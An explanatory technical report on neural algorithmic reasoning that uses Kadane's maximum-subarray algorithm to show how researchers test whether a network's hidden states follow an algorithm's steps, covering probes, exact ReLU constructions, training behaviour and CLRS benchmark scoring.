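# Checking whether a neural network's internal states follow an algorithm's steps, with Kadane's maximum-subarray algorithm as the example

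## What is being compared when a network is checked against an algorithm?

Neural algorithmic reasoning is a branch of machine learning in which researchers train neural networks to carry out known algorithms, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a graph. A neural network is a large formula whose adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training on examples. A trained network may give the same answers as an algorithm on thousands of inputs but compute them in another way. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) point out in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* that every correct sorting method produces the same ordered list, so an ordered list does not show that the network ran insertion sort, even if its training data recorded insertion sort step by step.

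To check whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers write down what the algorithm holds in memory after each step, try to recover the same quantities from the network's internal numbers at the matching point, and compare the two. They must first decide what the algorithm's memory consists of and what counts as a step in the network. The second decision is harder than it sounds. Kadane's algorithm for the maximum-subarray problem is a useful example because it is small enough to run by hand and carries only two numbers from one step to the next. No published study appears to have run the complete check on it, so most of the experimental evidence comes from other algorithms.

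### The maximum-subarray problem

Take a list of numbers x(1), ..., x(n), some of them negative. The maximum-subarray problem asks for the largest sum that any unbroken run of entries can have, where the run must contain at least one entry. The running example is

[-2, 1, -3, 4, -1, 2, 1, -5, 4]

and its answer is 6, from the run 4, -1, 2, 1. Without negative entries the problem would be trivial, since the whole array would win. Here the -1 is worth crossing, because the 2 and the 1 on the far side more than repay it. The -5 is not.

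A nine-entry array has 45 such runs, and a patient person could add up each one. Kadane's algorithm gets the answer in a single pass. The derivation in *The Maximum Subarray Problem & Kadane’s Algorithm*, a mathematician's account, splits the search in two: fix the position t where the run ends and find the best place to start it, then take the best result over all t. Call the largest sum of a run ending at t the current sum, c(t). A run that ends at t is either x(t) alone or some run ending at t-1 with x(t) added on. Since x(t) adds the same amount to every run it extends, the only one worth extending is the best run ending at t-1, and the algorithm already has that sum. So

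c(t) = max(x(t), c(t-1) + x(t)), starting from c(1) = x(1).

The best sum, b(t), is the largest current sum so far:

b(t) = max(b(t-1), c(t)), starting from b(1) = c(1).

After the last entry, b(n) is the answer. The rule for c(t) restarts the sum whenever the running total has gone negative, and the restarts below are at positions 2 and 4.

| t | x(t) | c(t-1) + x(t) | c(t) | b(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
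| 1 | -2 | none | -2 | -2 |
| 2 | 1 | -1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | -3 | -2 | -2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | -1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | -5 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The problem came from Ulf Grenander of Brown University, who was looking for bright regions in digitised images in the 1970s and simplified the task to one dimension to understand it better. Michael Shamos found a method that takes time proportional to n log n, and he and Jon Bentley suspected that no faster one existed. Shamos then described the problem at a Carnegie Mellon seminar, where the statistician Joseph Kadane proposed the single-pass method. Kadane devised it in less than a minute, according to Bentley's book *Programming Pearls*, as quoted in Mu's *The Maximum Segment Sum Problem*.

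In *Two Kadane Algorithms for the Maximum Sum Subarray Problem*, Kadane (2023) explained that the algorithm Bentley had published some forty years earlier was slightly different from the one he had in mind. Bentley's version allows an empty run with sum zero and updates s(t) = max(0, s(t-1) + x(t)). Kadane proved that s(t) = max(0, c(t)) at every step, so the two versions give the same answer whenever the array has a positive entry. Their intermediate values can still differ. On the running example, Bentley's version produces 0, 1, 0, 4, 3, 5, 6, 1, 5, which differs from the c(t) column at positions 1 and 3. A network that held these values would correctly return 6 but would differ from the table in two of nine rows. Whoever runs the check therefore has to choose a version beforehand, and the rest of this report uses the one in the table.

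### State, trace and step

The pair (c, b) is the algorithm's state: the values it carries from one step to the next. Nothing else about the past matters. The short array [1, -3] also ends in the state (-2, 1), the same pair that the running example reaches after three entries, and whatever numbers follow, the algorithm does exactly the same thing from there. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, write the general form as q(t) = δ(q(t-1), σ(t)), where q is the state, σ the new input and δ a fixed rule. For Kadane's algorithm, δ takes the old pair and the new entry and returns the new pair. (Their theorems assume finitely many possible states, which Kadane's algorithm has only once somebody limits the size of the entries and the length of the array.)

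A trace is the sequence of states on one input, so the last two columns of the table are the trace of the running example. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines an algorithm's execution this way and uses depth-first search, a method for exploring a graph, as an example. The state in that example includes a colour for each node, which marks how far the search has got with it, and the times when the search discovered the node and finished with everything beyond it. Much of the field uses recorded runs from the CLRS benchmark, a collection of thirty textbook algorithms. Its makers called the recorded values "hints", while *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024), a plain-text version, calls them "traces".

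The network's counterpart to the algorithm's state is its hidden state, the vector of activations that it carries from one step or layer to the next, depending on the kind of network. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes for a particular input, so they change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. A hidden state may contain a few dozen activations or many thousands, and none of them is labeled "current sum".

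A recurrent network takes in one entry at a time and computes h(t) = f(x(t), h(t-1)), with the same function f at every entry. Dive into Deep Learning's *Recurrent Neural Networks* gives the standard form, in which f multiplies the new input and the old hidden state by two weight matrices, adds the results and a constant vector, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. Since each step of the network handles one entry, h(5) is paired with the fifth row of the algorithm's table, (3, 4). But h(5) may contain more than those two values, because a hidden state could store all the data seen so far, as the same textbook points out.

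A graph network keeps a vector for each node of a graph. In each step, every node receives messages from its neighbours, combines them and updates its own vector. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (2019), Veličković, Ying and colleagues matched one such round of messages to one step of Bellman-Ford, a shortest-path algorithm in which every node keeps an estimate of its distance from the source and lowers it if the route through some neighbour is shorter. The two match well because both combine what the neighbours hold. The match is less close for a list. In the CLRS layout for insertion sort, which Mylonas and Spyropoulos describe, each entry becomes a node and every node exchanges messages with every other. With this layout, the running example would give nine vectors after each round, and the two numbers of Kadane's state could lie in any one of them or in some combination. The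 whole array is also available from the start, so the design allows the ninth entry to influence the hidden state in round one, when Kadane's algorithm has read only the -2.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have no built-in loop over the entries. They hold a vector for every position at every layer, so the hidden state needs two indices, h(t, l). Each layer adds to each vector the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes this running total, the residual stream, as a shared memory that the blocks keep updating. A "step" might then mean moving to the next position or to the next layer, and the result of the check can depend on which one is chosen.

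Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained transformers to track the order of a set of objects through a series of reshuffles, and worked out in advance how several possible methods would appear in the networks' internal states. A network that simulated the reshuffles one by one would complete one more state per layer. A network that combined neighbouring reshuffles, then combined the results, would double the number of reshuffles it had combined with each layer, so nine reshuffles would take about four layers instead of eight or nine. The trained networks followed the doubling pattern, some with an additional method based on parity, and the researchers found no evidence of one-by-one simulation. A check that looked for row t of the trace at layer t would fail on such a network, even though the correct state for every position appears after a few layers.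 Similarly, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that earlier states did not appear in earlier layers when the language model CodeLlama-13B processed text about the changing contents of boxes.

For Kadane's algorithm, pairing steps with input positions is more defensible, at least in a transformer where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Position t then has access to exactly the entries that the algorithm has read by step t.

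### Four claims that "it runs the algorithm" can mean

With the pairing fixed, someone who says that a network runs Kadane's algorithm might mean any of these, in rising order of strength:

1. The network's answers agree with the algorithm's.
2. An observer can decode c(t) and b(t) from the hidden state at step t.
3. The decoded values change from one step to the next by Kadane's rule.
4. The network uses those values to produce its answer.

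Agreement on final answers is the easiest kind to test, but it gives the least information about the steps a network took. Veličković and colleagues scored their Bellman-Ford networks both at the last step and averaged over all steps. The task was to predict, for each node, the node before it on the shortest path. On graphs of 20 nodes, a network trained only on this target got 95.56% right at the last step but 78.97% averaged over the steps. Their best network, which also trained on the intermediate distances, scored only slightly higher at the last step, at 96.84%, but averaged 97.13% over the steps.

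The extreme case is a memorised input-output mapping, a lookup table that pairs each input with its answer and does no adding or comparing. Liu and colleagues note that a network with a fixed number of layers can always memorise every answer for inputs of a given length, though it has to be exceptionally wide. Nine whole numbers between -5 and 5 can form 11^9 arrays, about 2.4 billion, so training is unlikely to produce a complete table. But a test covers only a few thousand arrays, and a network could easily memorise that many answers. If the test arrays also appeared in training, a network that had only memorised their answers would pass.

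Testing a network on new arrays rules out a lookup table of the training examples, but not crude rules that happen to suit the test. Adding up all the entries gives the right answer for every array without negative numbers, and picking the largest entry gives the right answer for every array without positive ones. Longer arrays are a harder test, since a lookup table for arrays of nine entries has no row for an array of ten. Every correct method still passes, and Saint Louis University's *Notes on Maximum Subarray Problem* lists five.

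So researchers turn to the hidden state, usually with a probe, a small model that they train to predict c(t) or b(t) from the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, credit a series of studies from 2015 onwards, many of them on language, with making probes popular. Jeffrey Elman had already analysed in 1991 how a recurrent network's hidden state moved as the network processed the words of a sentence. Barez and colleagues also urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information. For example, the recurrent network that stores every entry has everything needed to compute c(t) in its hidden state, so a sufficiently powerful probe could run Kadane's algorithm itself, whether or not the network ever does.

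Failure to decode a value is also ambiguous. Whenever c(t) is zero or less, the next current sum is just x(t+1), so current sums of -2 and -7 lead to the same later current sums. A network could therefore carry max(0, c(t)) together with b(t) and answer correctly on every array, including all-negative ones. A probe for c(t) might then fail at positions 1 and 3 of the running example, where c(t) is -2, because the network is running a close variant of the algorithm in the table.

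If a network follows the rule, changing one current sum should change the next. Decoded values that match the trace at every step automatically obey the recurrence, so checking the recurrence on those inputs adds no information. Inputs where a decoded value is wrong are more useful. Suppose the decoded current sum after the fourth entry is 5, where the table has 4. If the network computes each current sum from the one before, the next values should be 4, 6 and 7 instead of 3, 5 and 6, and the final answer should be 7. If the decoded value at the fifth entry is the correct 3, the network probably computed it some other way, perhaps by going back to the stored entries.

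Even if the decoded sum follows the rule at every step, it could be a by-product, and the answer could come from some other part of the network. As Li and colleagues point out, probing shows that information is present, not that the network uses it to make its prediction. To test whether the network uses the sum, an experimenter has to change it. For example, the experimenter could edit the hidden state after the fourth entry so that the current sum becomes 5, let the network continue, and check whether it now outputs 7. If it still outputs 6, the answer did not depend on the sum that the probe read.

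## Can a neural network carry out Kadane's recurrence exactly?

It can, and three units are enough. A unit is one entry of the hidden state, along with the weights that update it. A common kind applies the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Bentley's version of the algorithm, the one that allows an empty run, already has this form:

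s(t) = ReLU(s(t-1) + x(t)), starting from s(0) = 0.

This is a recurrent network with a single unit. Its recurrent weight (on its own previous value) and its input weight are both 1.

### From the clipped sum back to the current sum

The relation between the two versions, s(t) = max(0, c(t)), takes only a few lines to prove. Both options in the rule for c(t) contain x(t), so

c(t) = max(x(t), c(t-1) + x(t)) = x(t) + max(0, c(t-1)).

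If s(t-1) = max(0, c(t-1)), then c(t) = s(t-1) + x(t), and clipping both sides at zero gives s(t) = max(0, c(t)). The first step works because c(1) = x(1) and s(0) = 0.

So the unit does compute the current sum, as the input to its ReLU. At the third entry of the running example, the unit computes 1 - 3 = -2, which the ReLU changes to 0 before it is stored. A researcher can therefore find the table's -2 in this unit only by recording activations before the ReLU.

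The two versions give different answers on an array with only negative entries. For [-3, -1, -2], the current sums are -3, -1, -2 and the answer is -1, while Bentley's version produces 0, 0, 0 and answers 0. The -1 can't be recovered from s alone, because [-5, -4, -6] produces the same three zeros and its maximum is -4.

### The best sum, one step late

To keep the best sum, the network has to compute a maximum, and max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b - a). The ReLU term is the amount, if any, by which b exceeds a. A unit applies its ReLU last, so it can't add a afterward in the same step. Instead, one unit, d, can compute the excess, and another, m, can add it to the stored best sum on the next step.

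m(t) = m(t-1) + d(t-1)

d(t) = ReLU(s(t-1) - m(t-1) - d(t-1))

Both start at 0. Since m never goes negative, applying a ReLU to it changes nothing, so all three units can be ReLU units with weights of 1, -1 and 0.

The claim is that m(t) + d(t) is the largest value of s up to step t-1. Write r(t) for m(t) + d(t). Adding the two update rules gives

r(t) = r(t-1) + ReLU(s(t-1) - r(t-1)) = max(r(t-1), s(t-1)).

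Since r(0) = 0 and s is never negative, r(t) is the largest of s(0), ..., s(t-1), which proves the claim. The delay occurs because each unit reads the other units' values from the previous step. Adding a zero to the end of the input lets r include the last value of s.

| t | x(t) | s(t) | m(t) | d(t) | m(t) + d(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | -3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
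| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | -1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | -5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

In this example, m + d had already reached the answer, 6, by step 8 because s peaked at step 7. If the ninth entry had been 6 instead of 4, s(9) would have been 7, and m + d would not have reached 7 until step 10.

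In a naive row-by-row check, this network's m(t) + d(t) disagrees with the best sum b(t) in five of the nine rows of Kadane's table. If the comparison is shifted by one step, only the first row disagrees, because b(1) is negative.

Adding a fourth unit makes the network correct for the non-empty version too, provided that no entry is below some known limit -B. The new unit, n(t) = ReLU(-s(t-1) - x(t)), holds the negative part that s discards, so s(t) - n(t) = c(t). It starts at B, s(t-1) - n(t-1) + B replaces s(t-1) in the rule for d, and the answer is m + d - B. With B = 5, the array [-3, -1, -2] followed by a zero now gives -1.

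"Exactly" here means in ideal arithmetic, without rounding. Computers do round, but the usual 32-bit floating-point format represents every whole number up to about 16.8 million without error, so rounding hardly matters for arrays like these.

### A weight of 0.99 instead of 1

Small errors in the weights matter much more. Suppose the recurrent weight of s is 0.99 and everything else is correct. If every input is 1, then

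s(t) = 1 + 0.99 + ... + 0.99^(t-1) = 100(1 - 0.99^t).

After 16 steps s is about 14.9 instead of 16, and after 100 steps it is 63.4 instead of 100. However long the array is, s never exceeds 100. With a weight of 1.01, s is too large, reaching 17.3 after 16 steps and 170.5 after 100.

A short test could easily miss this. Rounded to the nearest whole number, the output is correct for arrays of up to ten ones and first goes wrong at eleven, where s is 10.47. The running example also passes, with a best sum of 5.88. Whenever s goes to zero, the accumulated error disappears, so the fault shows up on long arrays where the sum stays positive.

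The stored best sum, m, has no such protection. If m kept only 99% of its value at each step, a best sum of 6 would shrink to about 2.2 after 100 steps with s at zero.

In *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023) studied a closely related network, a single recurrent unit without a ReLU. It adds one amount for an opening bracket and another for a closing bracket, and should end at zero exactly when the two kinds are equally common. They proved that it does this for every sequence if and only if the two amounts are equal and opposite and the recurrent weight is exactly 1. The strings "(())" and "()()" rule out nearly every other recurrent weight, because both must end at zero. A shorter argument shows that Kadane's unit also needs a recurrent weight of exactly 1, because two inputs of 1 in a row must give twice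 the output of a single 1.

### Networks built to run larger dynamic programs

Kadane's algorithm is a very small case of dynamic programming, a method that builds the answer to a problem from stored answers to smaller versions of it. Hertrich and Skutella (2020), in *Provably Good Solutions to the Knapsack Problem via Neural Networks*, constructed an exact recurrent ReLU network for a much harder case. In the knapsack problem every item has a profit and a size, and the task is to find the most profitable selection that fits into a bag. The standard dynamic program considers one item at a time. It keeps a value f(p, i) for each profit level p, the smallest total size of any selection from the first i items that earns at least p. The best selection either leaves item i out or includes it, so

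f(p, i) = min(f(p, i-1), f(p - profit of i, i-1) + size of i).

Their network takes item i and the values for i-1 as inputs, and outputs the values for i. The algorithm's state is therefore in labeled output units, so finding it doesn't require a probe. Computing the minimum takes one ReLU, since min(a, b) = b - ReLU(b - a), the same trick used for d.

The hard part is looking up the earlier value that the knapsack rule needs, because the choice of value depends on the item's profit while a network's connections are fixed. Hertrich and Skutella connected every candidate value and added units that switch off all but the right one, which works because profits are whole numbers. The network's width therefore grows with the square of the largest profit it has to handle. Kadane's rule always reads the same two numbers, so three units are enough for arrays of any length.

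Hertrich and Skutella also built a smaller network that rounds the profits. For n items, it guarantees at least a fraction 1 - ε of the best profit with a width on the order of n⁴/ε². Some tradeoff between size and accuracy is unavoidable unless P = NP, because the knapsack problem is NP-hard and so no network of polynomial size can always find the exact optimum. They extended the approach to several other problems, including the longest common subsequence and the travelling salesperson. *Primitive Recursion without Composition* (2026) proves that exact recurrent ReLU networks with rational weights and a suitable stopping time compute precisely the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those that a program can compute using only loops whose length it fixes in advance.

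Graph networks suit dynamic programs for a different reason. In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced algorithmic alignment, a measure that applies when a network of n modules would simulate an algorithm if each module computed a particular function. The measure is n times the number of training examples needed to learn the hardest of these functions, and a smaller product means better alignment. In a graph network for Bellman-Ford, the shortest-path algorithm from the previous section, a module has to learn only one update. A plain feed-forward network has no repeated step, so it would have to learn the whole loop. The same reasoning favors a recurrent network for Kadane's algorithm. Xu and colleagues proved that better alignment reduces the number of examples needed, but only in a simplified setting where the modules train one after another on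 correct intermediate values.

Dudzik and Veličković (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, pointed out that the earlier case for dynamic programming in general rested on one worked example, Bellman-Ford. They supplied a general framework in which graph neural networks and dynamic programming both collect values along the edges of a graph and combine them. Neural networks do this by multiplying and adding, whereas Bellman-Ford adds and takes minima.

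Kadane's algorithm can be written as a shortest-path problem. The graph has a source, one node per position, and a sink. Node t has an edge from the source and another from node t-1, both of length -x(t), and every position has an edge of length 0 to the sink. The shortest distance from the source to node t is -c(t), and the shortest distance to the sink is -b(n), or -6 on the running example. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) showed that a graph network whose nodes take the minimum over incoming messages can represent the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm exactly. Such a network could therefore run Kadane's algorithm on n entries in n + 1 rounds.

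### What training finds

All of these constructions show that a network can express the algorithm, meaning that some setting of its weights runs it. Training usually uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error on the training examples, and it may reach a different setting. Xu and colleagues point out that a large enough feed-forward network can represent anything a graph network can, so any difference in their test accuracy must come from what they learn.

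When a trained network fails to carry out a step, it isn't always possible to tell whether the network can't express the step or is just hard to train. Hertrich and Skutella trained networks on a single step of the knapsack program and widened them until the error fell below a threshold. The width needed seemed to grow faster than linearly with the largest profit, which is consistent with their construction. But they acknowledge that the narrower networks may have been able to express the step and been hard to train.

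When networks are trained to count, their weights usually end up close to the known exact solution but don't match it. El-Naggar and colleagues trained their one-unit counters to judge whether a sequence had more opening than closing brackets. Counters without a constant term that were trained on sequences of eight brackets were perfect at that length and averaged 92.7% accuracy at length 50. Longer training sequences brought the weights closer to the two conditions for exact counting, but the weights did not meet them. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde had earlier trained single-unit networks on sequences of up to 50 brackets in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022). These included ReLU networks and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a gated memory. The LSTMs were almost perfect on sequences of up to 100 brackets, but at 1,000 brackets they got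 every sequence wrong, as did nine of the ten best ReLU networks. The tenth got 4% right. The 0.99 example would lead us to expect such failures on long sequences.

To test whether gradient descent just has trouble finding the exact weights, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started from them in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They took recurrent networks that already solved three small formal languages and trained them further. On balanced brackets, the test loss began 0.8% above the theoretical optimum. It rose to 1.0% above with ordinary training, 5.0% with L1 regularisation and 4.4% with L2, which add a penalty for the absolute and squared size of the weights respectively. The drift without a penalty was slight, and they tried only one strength of each penalty, but every version moved away from the solution. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024),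 in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, had already found that the correct network for one simple language was not an optimum of the usual training objectives.

This is unsurprising for a unit like Kadane's, since both penalties are smaller for a weight of 0.99 than for a weight of 1. Abudy and colleagues prefer to penalise the number of bits needed to write the weights as fractions, because 1 takes fewer bits than 99/100. In their experiments, this penalty mostly kept the exact networks or found shorter ones that did nearly as well. Gradient descent can't optimise it directly, so they used a much slower evolutionary search.

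Yet L1 regularisation worked well for Bellman-Ford. In *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a minimum-taking graph network on two steps of the algorithm, using a handful of small graphs. The test error was 0.006 with the L1 penalty and 0.288 without it. They then ran the trained network three times in a row to cover six steps. On graphs of 1,000 nodes, the unpenalised network's error rose from 0.018 to 0.095, while the penalised network's rose only from 0.0035 to 0.0041. *MINAR* (2026), a paper on reading circuits from weights, recovered the Bellman-Ford computation from a network of this kind.

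The difference probably comes from how much Nerem and colleagues built in. Their network already took minima, and they chose training graphs that no network could fit with fewer nonzero weights than Bellman-Ford needs. They proved that when the loss includes a penalty on the number of nonzero weights, any network whose loss is close enough to the minimum must approximate Bellman-Ford on graphs of every size. Wittig and colleagues later proved a similar guarantee with a penalty that gradient descent can use, and they needed only K + 1 training graphs for K steps. Both results assume a network with a low enough loss, and neither guarantees that gradient descent will find one.

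These theorems also do not apply directly to Kadane's algorithm. The theorem by Nerem and colleagues assumes that no edge has negative length, but in the shortest-path version of Kadane's problem, every positive entry produces a negative edge. Both theorems also fix the number of steps in advance, while Kadane's algorithm needs more steps as the array gets longer.

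## How are networks trained and scored on an algorithm's intermediate steps?

Researchers can steer a network towards a particular algorithm by training it to predict the algorithm's intermediate values as well as the answer. Much of the field takes those values from CLRS-30, a collection of thirty algorithms that Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2022) presented in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark*. They selected the thirty, including Kadane's algorithm, from 94 algorithms and data structures in the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. They recorded intermediate values because a small set of inputs and outputs may not be enough to identify the algorithm that produced them.

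### What the benchmark records

Each recorded run has inputs, outputs and hints. The inputs and outputs are recorded once, and the hints are recorded at every step. The format treats every problem as a graph, so for Kadane's algorithm each array entry becomes a node. A recorded value belongs to a node, an edge (a pair of nodes) or the whole graph. Each value also has one of five types, and the type determines the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

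| Type | What it holds | Usual loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| scalar | a number | squared error | the current sum |
| categorical | one of K classes | cross-entropy | a node's colour in depth-first search |
| mask | yes or no | binary cross-entropy | whether Bellman-Ford has reached a node |
| mask_one | a mark on exactly one node | cross-entropy over the nodes | the entry that a loop is reading |
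| pointer | a link from each node to some node | cross-entropy over the nodes | the previous item in a sorted list |

Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right option. It is 0.22 if that probability is 0.8, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. (The benchmark's paper calls each recorded value a "probe", which has nothing to do with the small decoding models that go by that name elsewhere.)

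The hints can be coarser than the textbook's steps. Textbook insertion sort moves a new entry back one place at a time, but the recorded run puts it in the right place in one step, because a graph network can examine all the places at once. Veličković and colleagues also tried to make each set of hints predictable from the previous set with a single round of messages. Few steps of Kadane's algorithm can be skipped this way, since each current sum depends on the one before.

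Their paper works through the hints for insertion sort and three other algorithms, but not for Kadane's, whose hints are listed in the benchmark's code. Most of them follow from the algorithm. The lecture pseudocode in *Linear time algorithm for maximum subarray* keeps the current sum and the start of its run, the best sum and both ends of its run, and a loop index. Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022) mention one more hint in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, a pointer that records the order of the nodes and never changes. The table below is a reconstruction of the list from these two sources, with values for two steps of the running example, from entry 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5.

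| Hint | Location and type | After entry 3 | After entry 4 | After entry 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entry being read | node, mask_one | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| start of the current run | node, mask_one | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| current sum | graph, scalar | -2 | 4 | 3 |
| start of the best run | node, mask_one | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| end of the best run | node, mask_one | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| best sum | graph, scalar | 1 | 4 | 4 |
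| order of the nodes | node, pointer | fixed | fixed | fixed |

Everything except the order changes at entry 4, where the algorithm restarts. At entry 5 only the index and the current sum change.

The positions are included because the benchmark's expected output is the location of the best run. The current sum and the best sum are enough to find the largest sum, but to return the run itself, the algorithm must also keep track of its position. For example, the array [1, -3] and the first three entries of the running example have the same current and best sums, but the best run is entry 1 in the short array and entry 2 in the running example. A mask_one always marks some node, so the benchmark's task is the version of the problem that doesn't allow an empty run.

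### One step of the network

The benchmark's standard architecture has an encoder, a processor and a decoder. In a typical version described by Ibarz and colleagues, the encoder multiplies each input and each current hint by learned weights to get a vector of 128 numbers. It then adds up the vectors that belong to the same node, the same edge or the graph as a whole.

Take the step from entry 4 to entry 5. Node 5's vector combines its value, -1, with its position in the array and its marks, which are all off. The graph's vector combines the two sums, both 4. The processor, a graph network, now carries out one round of messages. Write z(i) for node i's vector joined end to end with the node's hidden state from the previous step. Node i receives

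m(i) = max over all j of M(z(i), z(j), e(i, j), g),

where e(i, j) is the vector of the edge, g is the vector of the graph and M is a small network with three layers. The maximum applies to each number in the vector separately. The new hidden state is h(i) = R(z(i), m(i)), where R is a single layer. Each node also sends a message to itself, so nine nodes send 81 messages per round. M and R stay the same at every step and for arrays of every length.

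The decoder, which is mostly linear, then predicts the next hints from the hidden states. Here it should predict a current sum of 3, a mark on entry 5, and an unchanged best run. The encoder takes these predictions as input at the next step. After the last step, the decoder predicts the outputs.

Like a probe, a hint decoder reads c(t) from the hidden state. But researchers usually train a probe on a finished network, whereas the hint loss trains the network itself to make the sum readable. The next step receives both the predicted hints and the old hidden states, so the network may not use the predicted sum even when it is perfectly accurate. Veličković and colleagues note that networks trained on hints usually deviate from the algorithm in subtle ways.

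Training reduces the hint loss and the output loss together. Ibarz and colleagues average the first over hints and steps and the second over outputs:

loss = (sum of all hint errors) / (H × T) + (sum of all output errors) / K,

for H hints, T steps and K outputs. They turned the fixed pointer into an input, because predicting it is trivial and a network can overfit to its values at the training length. That leaves six hints. On the running example, six hints over eight steps make 48 predictions, so one wrong current sum has a weight of 1/48, while one wrong endpoint has a weight of 1/2. An occasional bad sum costs the network very little.

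### Teacher forcing and rollout

In a test, the network has no correct hints and must continue from its own predictions, which is called a rollout. During training, researchers can instead give the network the correct hints at each step, whatever it predicted. This is called teacher forcing.

The two can make the same network look very different. Suppose that a network applies Kadane's rule but adds 0.1 to each new current sum after the first. From entry 4 on, it would produce these values:

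| Entry | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct current sum | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| With teacher forcing | 4.1 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| In a rollout | 4.1 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 1.5 | 5.6 |

With teacher forcing the error is always 0.1. In the rollout it grows with every entry until the next restart.

During training, Veličković and colleagues compromised by giving their networks the correct hints with probability 0.5 at each step. At any point, a network therefore had about a one in a thousand chance of running the next ten steps without a correction. A test array of 64 entries requires 63 steps in a row without one. The networks do get some help in the test, since the number of recorded hints determines how many steps they run.

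Ibarz and colleagues explain that the earlier model needed correct hints because, without them, the loss tended to grow without limit on algorithms with scalar hints, such as Kadane's, which has two. The network encodes each wrong number again at the next step and can amplify it. The researchers stabilized training by using smaller starting weights for the scalar hints and capping the size of each update's gradient, and then dropped teacher forcing. Teacher forcing made performance significantly worse on sorting and on Kruskal's spanning-tree algorithm, but better on simple string matching.

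They also changed how the model feeds its predictions back to the encoder. The earlier model converted each predicted mark into a definite choice of node, which blocks the gradient, so training could not use an error at step 7 to correct the choice at step 5 that caused it. Their version passes on the probabilities instead.

### Why the score covers endpoints

Veličković and colleagues excluded every task whose answer is a number, because the score would depend on how a network represents numbers. Two earlier groups had used different measures for shortest-path lengths, one with binary numbers and the other with floating-point numbers. Veličković and colleagues kept shortest-path algorithms as tasks of choosing edges, with the lengths only as hints, which do not count towards the score. In the maximum-subarray task, the answer is the positions of the first and last entries of the best run,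 4 and 7 in the running example, and the current sum and the best sum are hints.

The score is micro-F1, an average that equals the share of correct choices when the network must choose exactly one node. The network chooses two endpoints for each array, so a score of 87.86% could mean that both are right in anywhere from 75.7% to 87.9% of arrays.

A network can get every endpoint right even when its trace is wrong. In the rollout above, all the current sums from entry 4 on are wrong, but the largest is still at entry 7 and its run still starts at entry 4, so the network would get full marks. It would also get full marks if all its sums were half the correct size, since halving every sum doesn't change which one is largest. But if two separate runs have sums of 6.00 and 5.99, an error of 0.02 can make a network with an almost perfect trace choose the wrong run and get both endpoints wrong.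 Longer arrays contain more runs, so there are more chances for two sums to be this close.

### Scores on the maximum-subarray task

The usual test is to train on arrays of up to 16 entries and score on arrays of 64. (The benchmark's paper says that all its random numbers lie between 0 and 1. That can't be right for this task, which is trivial without negative entries.)

| Network | Year | Trained with hints | Score at 64 entries |
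|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer graph network | 2022 | yes | 65.23% |
| Ibarz and colleagues | 2022 | yes | 76.36% |
| FloydNet | 2026 | yes | 86.20% |
| FloydNet | 2026 | no | 80.57% |
| Mohsenvand, one network per task | 2026 | no | 87.86% |
| Mohsenvand, one network for all thirty tasks | 2026 | no | 87.55% |

Veličković and colleagues tested the first five baselines, which are now mainly of historical interest. Four of the five scored below 25%, including a standard message-passing network that scored 20.30%, down from 95.13% at the training length. The fifth, the pointer graph network, sends messages only along links that the inputs and hints supply. Here those links include the order of the array, which probably helped it score higher.

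Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026) reported the FloydNet results in January. Their network keeps a vector for every ordered pair of nodes and updates the pair (i, k) by combining (i, j) and (j, k) for every j. This design allows an obvious alternative to Kadane's method. A first and a last entry determine a run, so the network has room to store the sum of every run. It could build the sums of long runs from those of shorter ones and pick the largest, without computing any current sums.

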